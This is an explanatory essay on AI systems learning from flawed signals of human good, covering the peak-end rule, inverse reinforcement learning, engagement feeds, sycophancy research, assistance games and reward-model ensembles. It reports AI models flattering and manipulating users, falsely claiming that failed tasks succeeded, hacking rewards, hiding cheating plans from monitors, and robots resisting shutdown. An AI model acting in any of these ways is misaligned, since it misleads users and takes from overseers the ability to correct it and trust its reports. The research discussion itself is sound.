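In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the smile recogniser also counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A powerful enough machine might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which would be much easier to make than happy people.

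In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, saying that Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied that we call the machine stupid only because it misses what we wanted. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the machine is its code, so there is no separate machine to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. He added that while the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody has the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the faces outnumber the people frowning at it. Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky relied on particular examples and hadn't demonstrated a general problem.

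Hibbard is right that a recogniser could learn to reject tiny pictures, and today's image classifiers easily distinguish drawings from faces. But a machine's ability to tell two things apart doesn't determine which one it pursues. Couples who use contraception know they won't conceive, and they have sex anyway. Hibbard's machine might understand what its designers meant by happiness and still pursue whatever its recogniser scored highly. A recogniser that is accurate on ordinary faces may also fail on the unusual cases that a powerful search finds, as the overoptimisation of reward models suggests.

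In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that the recogniser would keep learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. This was a relevant difference, though Yudkowsky didn't see it as one, because people could correct new mistakes as they appeared. But they could do so only if they noticed the mistakes in time and the machine hadn't influenced their agreement.

Recognising smiles perfectly would not be enough, because drugs can produce real smiles on real faces. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the smiley-face argument but admitted that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The error didn't depend on faces, because by then he wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction. In Rayo and Becker's terms, the machine could lower everyone's reference point instead of improving their harvest.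 Hibbard remained fairly hopeful about the learning itself. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he says people are good at learning what others value.

### Choosing the longer pain

A machine could ask people how an experience went instead of watching their faces, but sincere answers can rank experiences in the wrong order. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most of the students found those extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant.

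The students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After a minute the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. It fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra half-minute. The researchers then asked each student which trial he would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. A student trying to minimise his pain would have chosen the short trial, because the long one contained all the same pain and more.

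Most of the students misremembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. On average they knew that it had lasted longer, but this had little to do with what they chose. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, on which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. Suppose discomfort is 8 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 6:

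| | Total discomfort over all the seconds | Average of worst and last moments |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 60 × 8 = 480 | 8 |
| Long trial | 480 + 30 × 7 = 690 | 7 |

The long trial involves 44% more discomfort but gets a better score. The rule also explains why some students chose the short trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, divided almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so attending to the dial didn't cause the effect.

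Kahneman and colleagues reject one possible defense of the students, that a better memory is worth half a minute of mild discomfort, because nobody mentioned such an advantage. They also doubt that any student would have kept his hand in the water if offered a towel after the first minute. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't test it.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors briefly left the tip of the colonoscope still at the end of some patients' examinations. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another.

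The effect is less dependable outside single episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites work in which it weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. When people judged whole days, the average of their feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted their judgement, and they largely ignored how the day had ended. Scharbert (2025) calls the evidence from daily life mixed, and Back (2025), a co-author of the same study, reports that the effects depended on how researchers worded the question. So a machine might learn more by asking people about last week than by asking them to rate each episode as soon as it ends. But a reward model trained on the students' choices would predict them correctly by favouring the longer pain.

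### Working backwards from choices

To infer what people value from what they choose, a program needs an assumption about how they choose. A common one is that people usually take the better option but sometimes slip. If $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the probability of choosing it is proportional to $\exp(\beta V(a))$:

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta V(b))}$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At $\beta=0$ she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is very large she nearly always picks the best one. The learner works backwards from the observed choices to the values that make them most likely. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning.

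Locke's drinker shows how it can go wrong. He weighs 5 units of pleasure tonight against 8 units of pain tomorrow, but he halves tomorrow's pain, so the tavern seems worth $5-4=1$ and staying at home is worth 0. With $\beta=1$, he goes to the tavern with probability

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}\approx 0.73$$

A learner that treats this as his considered preference will estimate that the tavern is worth 1 unit more to him than home, although the tavern is worth 3 units less than home if tomorrow's pain counts in full.

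Suppose the learner is unsure which of these two values is right, and sees him go out on 7 evenings out of 10. If he were choosing by the full value of −3, he would go out on about 5% of evenings. The observations therefore favour the wrong hypothesis by more than four million to one, and watching him for another month would make the learner more confident in it.

The mistake is in the assumption about how he chooses. A better learner would allow that he may give too little weight to tomorrow. But then two explanations would fit his evenings equally well: the headache is worth 8 and he halves it, or it is worth 4 and he counts it in full. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in general, a learner can't separate what someone wants from how poorly he pursues it by observing only his behaviour, even if the learner prefers simpler explanations.

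More varied observations can help distinguish the two explanations. If the headache came on the same night, the drinker's visits would fall to about 5% of evenings under the first explanation but stay at 73% under the second. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues built a learner that uses such clues. In one of their examples, a man prefers a vegetarian café but gives in whenever he passes a doughnut shop. If he takes a longer route to avoid the shop, that is evidence that he regards the doughnut as a temptation.

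Such evidence can show that the drinker gives the future less weight than the present, but not that he is wrong to do so. The learner needs a separate standard to judge that, such as what the drinker himself thinks when he is sober.

### When people stay longer and are worse off

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan apply the same idea to online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a platform that aims to make its users better off but observes only their engagement, such as how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and they measure her welfare by her deliberate side's assessment.

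A simplified version of the model goes as follows. While a user is still interested, each item in her feed is worth $v$ to her deliberate side and costs $W$, the value of the time it takes. After each item she remains interested with probability $q$. Once she has lost interest, her deliberate side would stop, but impulse carries her on to one more item with probability $p$, and then perhaps to another. On average,

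$$\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$
$$\text{value to her}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{p\,W}{1-p}$$

With $v=3$ and $W=1$, three possible feeds compare like this:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes raise engagement, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other nearly eliminates it. A platform that looked only at items viewed would choose the tempting feed. If it then raised $p$ to 0.92, she would view 16.5 items a session and be 1.5 units worse off than if she had never opened the app. A user who foresaw this would delete the app, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and his co-authors compare to going cold turkey.

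Evidence suggests that people use social media more than they want to. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people money to use their phones less and a tool for limiting their own use. From the responses, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model, but it implies that self-control problems do not explain most use.

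In a study of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference. They showed people tweets that the platform's algorithm had picked, along with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm picked more tweets that were angry and partisan, and people didn't prefer the political tweets it picked. Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced the anger but may have shown them more of the views they already held.

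### Flattery learned from approval

Asking people to rate answers avoids some of these problems, because rating is more deliberate than scrolling. But people like agreement. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined the human comparisons that developers use to train assistants. They found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

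Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Reward models usually apply the choice rule to pairs of answers, with $\beta=1$. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer over the honest one 60% of the time. The reward model gives the flattering answer a reward that is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If developers train the assistant on this reward with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the original odds of flattery by $\exp(0.41/\lambda)$. If those odds were even and $\lambda=0.1$, the trained assistant gives the flattering answer about 98% of the time, though raters chose it only 60% of the time.

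Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of its absurd praise for bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

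OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

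The company only believes this was the cause, and no outsider has repeated the training. There is better evidence that the checks failed. The update scored well on two measures of approval, but the testers who felt vaguely uneasy about it turned out to be right. Users' reactions did lead the company to correct the mistake, but they were public complaints about how the model behaved over many conversations, which a button under each answer doesn't record.

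In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour the user was inclined towards, including drug use, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward such behaviour, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the problem. Adding safety training or a second model as a judge helped in some cases, but in others it made the manipulation more subtle. Real users may be less predictable than simulated ones, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in practice.

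Raters can also approve of an answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval didn't make a model better at answering questions about long texts, but that people with only a few minutes to check its answers accepted wrong ones 24 percentage points more often than they did before the training.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who had discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Science* published an expanded version in 2026,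 with a third experiment and similar results. Participants may not have acted on the intentions they reported, and some may have been in the right. But Daniel's thumbs-up would have been poor evidence that the assistant had helped him.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of flattery, one-sided facts and validation, in experiments with 3,285 people who discussed political topics with chatbots. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed these chatbots mainly because they felt validated. This suggests that an assistant could be pleasant and still give people the facts on both sides, though it may be difficult to train one. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found in the same year that training five models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models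 also agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when users said they were sad.

### Why use people's reactions at all?

A company can collect millions of people's reactions a day as ratings, whereas learning how its advice affected their lives would take years. Relying on these reactions also respects people's own views of their lives, including tastes that a designer doesn't share. Without them, designers would have to decide what is good for strangers. Locke's physician would probably favor using the ratings, since he left it to his patient to weigh wine against eyesight.

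Reported satisfaction also predicts what people do. In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed surveys of nearly 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave lower scores to their job, home or relationship were more likely to leave it later, and the pattern was nearly linear. A single score predicted leaving better than a set of facts about the person's income and circumstances. This makes the scores hard to dismiss as noise, although leaving isn't the same as being badly off. Remembered pain similarly helps predict whether a patient will come back for another colonoscopy, even if it misstates how much pain there was.

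One proposed improvement is to ask people for more considered judgements. A platform could ask users a week later whether their time was well spent, as some already do, and train its system to predict the answer. This would help with Daniel and the tempting feed. Another is to measure well-being more directly, by asking people how they feel at random moments and adding up their ratings. That would avoid the peak-end error, but it would miss whatever matters to people besides feeling, such as whether Daniel's sister really has forgiven him.

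The two improvements can also conflict, as the cold-water experiment shows. Kahneman and colleagues end by asking whether doctors may prolong a painful procedure just to leave the patient with a better memory. Few patients would agree to this if someone described it to them, yet most people who had tried both versions would pick the longer one. The first choice rests on a clear description and the second on experience, and we normally consider both good grounds for a choice. Kahneman and colleagues think there may be no straightforward answer. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiment raises no serious ethical dilemma.

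Armitage thinks doctors who added the extra minutes without telling the patient would be acting paternalistically, even though those minutes might bring people back for tests that could save their lives. Patients would want to know about additional pain, and they can't refuse it unless they are told. Telling them might remove the benefit, but nobody has tested that. The same objection applies to a machine that replaces people's choices with its own estimate of their good without telling them.

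People can avoid some of this paternalism by setting the limits themselves, as many did with the tool in Allcott's phone experiment. A system that enforces a limit the user chose last week follows her judgement rather than the designer's. But she may change her mind, and the system then has to decide which of her judgements to follow. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. These users had thought about what they wanted and argued for it in public, so it would be unfair to call their preference an impulse, though months of flattering conversation may have helped to produce it.

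Time away from a product gives people another view of it. In an experiment before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants reported feeling slightly happier, and afterwards they used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up. Their later judgement was better informed because they had now lived both with and without Facebook, but the month away had also changed their habits, as years of use had done before.

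## How can a decision-maker use a signal without mistaking it for the goal?

If people's reactions are imperfect evidence of what is good for them, a machine should treat them as evidence and keep checking them against something else. Descartes and Locke gave people similar advice about their own feelings.

Descartes ends his *Meditations on First Philosophy* by explaining how we can correct errors like the thirst of a patient with dropsy. He says that our senses are right about the body's good more often than not, that we can nearly always use more than one of them to examine a thing, that memory connects the present with the past, and that we now know what causes the errors. The patient can see that his legs are swollen, remember that he felt worse after drinking yesterday, and learn from a doctor why the disease makes him thirsty.

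These checks help because they can fail independently. If the patient only checks his dry throat again an hour later, he gets the same answer from the same faulty source. Descartes adds that when the senses, memory and understanding all agree, we are not deceived, because God is no deceiver. Without that guarantee, all three could be wrong at once.

Locke thinks the mind can usually suspend a desire before it leads to action and consider whether satisfying it would make us happier. He calls this power the source of all liberty and compares examination to "consulting a guide". But on his own theory only uneasiness moves the will, so something has to make us uneasy enough to stop and think. He answers that we constantly desire happiness in general, which gives us a reason to check that a particular pleasure is part of it. He admits that torture or a violent passion can make such thought impossible,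 though he adds that anyone who can control himself in front of a prince can do so alone.

A person needs a source of information independent of the signal and a motive to consult it. Paul Brand's leprosy patients and Locke's drunkard had the information but not enough motive to act on it.

### Treating a reward as evidence

A robot usually maximises the reward its designer gives it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot instead treat this stated reward as evidence of the reward the designer intended. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. The stated reward is therefore evidence of what she intended in those situations, but may be no evidence of what she would want in others.

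Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote for features such as grass and dirt, $w^*$ the weights she intended, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature the robot meets there when it follows her stated reward. Then

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ measures how good the resulting behaviour would be if she intended $w^*$. The number $\beta$ measures how well she writes rewards, and $\tilde Z$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

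Suppose the training field has a dirt path of 6 squares and a shortcut of 4 squares across grass. Each dirt square costs 1, and the robot doesn't know whether a grass square costs 1 or 2. The designer could write a reward that sends the robot along the path or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. With $\beta=1$, she would do this with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$ if grass costs 2, and 0.12 if it costs 1. There is also a red terrain that never appeared in training, which might be lava, worth −20 a square, or gold, worth +20. The robot starts with all four combinations equally likely:

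| What the designer may have intended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 2, red is worth −20 | 25% | 44% |
| Grass costs 2, red is worth +20 | 25% | 44% |
| Grass costs 1, red is worth −20 | 25% | 6% |
| Grass costs 1, red is worth +20 | 25% | 6% |

The robot has learned a lot about grass, but its training field had no red squares. The formula therefore multiplies any weight on red by zero, and the robot has learned nothing about red.

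The robot then reaches a place where the direct route has 3 dirt squares and 1 red one, and the detour has 8 dirt squares. Each dirt square scores −1, and the stated reward gives 0 for red because the designer never thought of it. A robot that takes this reward literally scores the direct route at −3 and the detour at −8, so it crosses the red square. It makes the same choice if it is uncertain about red but plans for the average, because the possible values for lava and gold average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible. If red is lava, at −20, the direct route scores −23, so the robot takes the detour.

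The cautious detour saves 15 if the red square is lava but gives up 25 if it is gold. At even odds, crossing is better on average, so planning for the worst makes sense only if unfamiliar things are more often disastrous than wonderful, or if a disaster would be much worse than its score here. Asking the designer first would be better than either crossing or detouring blindly. The robot would then get 17 if the square is gold and −8 if it is lava, an average of 4.5, so the answer is worth up to 7.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect such questions to be important.

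Worst-case planning also depends on where zero is set for each possible reward. Suppose two plans are worth 10 and 8 under one hypothesis, and 1 and 2 under another. Their worst cases are 1 and 2, so the robot picks the second plan. If we subtract 9 from both values under the first hypothesis, the first plan still scores 2 higher under that hypothesis, but the worst cases become 1 and −1, so the robot switches to the first plan. In the researchers' tests, setting zero at the value of the average behaviour in training worked best.

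They tested the method in small simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava. The training grids had no lava. When the robot could recognise each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It usually avoided it too when it received only 50 raw measurements of each square and had no category for lava. It did much worse when it relied on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier labelled every lava square as one of those three.

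In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but afterwards one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to the target that both sensors identified. This is close to what Descartes recommends, although it would have failed if both sensors had misread lava in the same way.

### Learning the goal through cooperation

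*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. At each step both act and see what the other did, so the robot keeps learning about the reward from the person's actions instead of relying on a single statement of it. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her coffee without wanting coffee itself.

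Because both players benefit when the robot understands, the person has a reason to teach. In one of their examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she worked alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a general preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. A robot that assumed people were only trying to do their own tasks well would misread those who were trying to teach it.

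The same uncertainty can give a robot a reason to let someone switch it off. Suppose it estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 6 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth −0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets her decide, and she decides correctly 90% of the time, the average is 2.84. But if the robot is 95% sure that the plan is worth 6, going ahead is worth 5.2 on average and asking the same owner is worth only 5.08, so it goes ahead without asking.

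If a robot's confidence about what a person wants is justified, the person is better off when it doesn't ask. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can always do better than one that simply obeys. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports the same trade-off in simulated games. The less rational an agent believed a person to be, the more uncertain it had to be before it preferred to ask.

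These games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might learn. Early experiments usually involved at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a building task in Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, and reports that its assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly, but only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the assistant to learn, over many rounds, policies that together come within a fixed factor of the best joint policy. The research has therefore made more progress on finding good policies than on dealing with a wrong list of goals.

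### When the true goal is missing

A learner can only weigh the hypotheses it has. If none of them is right, more evidence makes it more confident in the least bad one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's mistake causes this. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

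If $\theta=1$, the risky action is worth $-50$ to the person, but the faulty robot values it at 54. The robot takes that action even if it knows $\theta$ exactly, and it ignores an order to shut down. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average value to the person by 2.5. All the other cases together can add at most 1.45, so the robot isn't worth switching on, whatever the person tells it.

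Programming the robot to obey the shutdown order whatever it calculates can give the person an average of 0.9, but a faulty robot will still avoid the place where the order works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot that works properly shut down at once. Carey also tries a reward that makes the robot indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, but the robot still avoids the button whenever that brings even a tiny benefit.

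Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the problem can arise without a typing error. Suppose a robot is unsure which of two rewards is correct. If it acts now, it can achieve 4 under either reward by compromising. If it shuts down, people will achieve 6 by themselves. If it stays on and learns which reward is correct, it can achieve 10. The robot would rather shut down than act now, but it prefers to stay on and learn. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. A robot that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start.

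Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between two research groups. MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, objects to the programme of CHAI, the group Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley.

Defenders can reply that if one of the two rewards is correct, the robot is right to stay on, because people get 10 instead of 6. On this view, the problem is that the true reward may be missing from the list, not that the robot learns too well. I think this reply is correct, but people want an off switch largely in case the designers got the list wrong.

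A longer list of possible rewards would help, but in practice an agent can't reason over all of them. Even with a complete list, the agent would need to know what mistakes people make.

Another reply is that a robot can detect when none of its hypotheses fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) has the robot check how well its best hypothesis explains a person's actions, and learn less from them when the fit is poor. If someone keeps pushing a robot's arm away from her laptop, and the robot has no concept of laptops, its hypotheses should explain the pushes poorly. But a wrong hypothesis can fit well. The learner that watched Locke's drinker predicted he would be at the tavern on 73% of evenings, and he was there on 70%, so this check would not have caught the error. The method also can't distinguish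 a goal missing from the robot's hypotheses from a mistaken model of how people choose.

Some defenders make the more modest claim that a learner with a roughly right list could be safe for a while, as long as research on human values keeps up with what machines can do. This is possible, but it makes safety depend on that research. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative learner will respect shutdown under certain conditions. The learner must be able to work out the person's values, know whatever she has observed, and control its own shutdown, and she must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions exclude faulty robots, which are the ones people most need to be able to shut down.

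*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can secure all the usual requirements for accepting correction in every situation where an agent can shut itself down or permanently rewrite its own reward. It proposes several separate rewards in strict order, with safety above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for the agent disabling its off switch. However, even a tiny gain in safety then outranks any gain at the task, and designers still have to write the safety rewards correctly.

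### Several signals with the same flaw

Descartes also suggested comparing several sources. Suppose each of three checks is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in only one case in a thousand. But if half of each check's errors come from a flaw they share, all three are wrong together about 5% of the time, and adding more checks with the same flaw can't bring this below 5%.

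In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this with reward models, training several on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They scored each answer by the lowest rating any model gave it, or subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. Disagreement measures uncertainty here, much as it did for the robot's two sensors. These scoring methods nearly eliminated overoptimisation when the researchers picked the best of many answers, and reduced it in reinforcement learning. This requires training and running several models instead of one.

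Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that such groups of models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Groups whose members had separate initial training did better than groups whose members differed only in the last stage of training. But the members all shared some errors. If all the models overrate answers written as lists, for example, their agreement on those answers can be mistaken for certainty.

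A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues suggests that using models from different companies is only a partial solution. They compared over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. So replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing its answers with another model's.

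Also in 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that language models acting as graders often accepted an answer that was only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The weakness appeared in models from several developers. Training a grader on empty answers marked as wrong made it much more robust, but this fix works only for errors someone has already found.

### Checking against slower outcomes

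A check is more likely to be independent if it measures the outcome itself. A month after advising Daniel, a company could ask him whether he and his sister are speaking, rather than asking a second model whether the advice was good. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why people often learn little from slow outcomes. Farmers improved their methods because a harvest came every year and depended fairly directly on what they had done. Traditional healers mostly didn't improve theirs, because many patients recovered anyway and the healers couldn't tell whether the remedy had helped. Like an illness, Daniel's quarrel could resolve on its own, so the company would need many such cases, and ideally a comparison group that received different advice.

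Occasional checks can also miss rare failures. If an assistant manipulates 2% of its users, a random sample of 20 conversations has a one in three chance of including at least one manipulated user, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. Even then, the person who reads the conversation has to recognise the manipulation.

The company also has to decide how to use the results. If it trains the assistant on them, the assistant can learn to exploit them too, as when OpenAI's model learned to stop writing about its plans to cheat. Even using the check only to choose the best version makes it less informative, because the winner's score was probably raised partly by luck. Leaving some checks out of training and selection keeps them informative, but the company then can't use some of its best information to improve or choose the assistant.

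Waiting can also do harm, and Descartes concedes that we often have to act before we have time to examine things carefully. Locke advises examining a desire as far as "the weight of the thing requires". Someone touching a hot stove should pull her hand away at once, but Daniel can usually wait until morning to send his sister another message.
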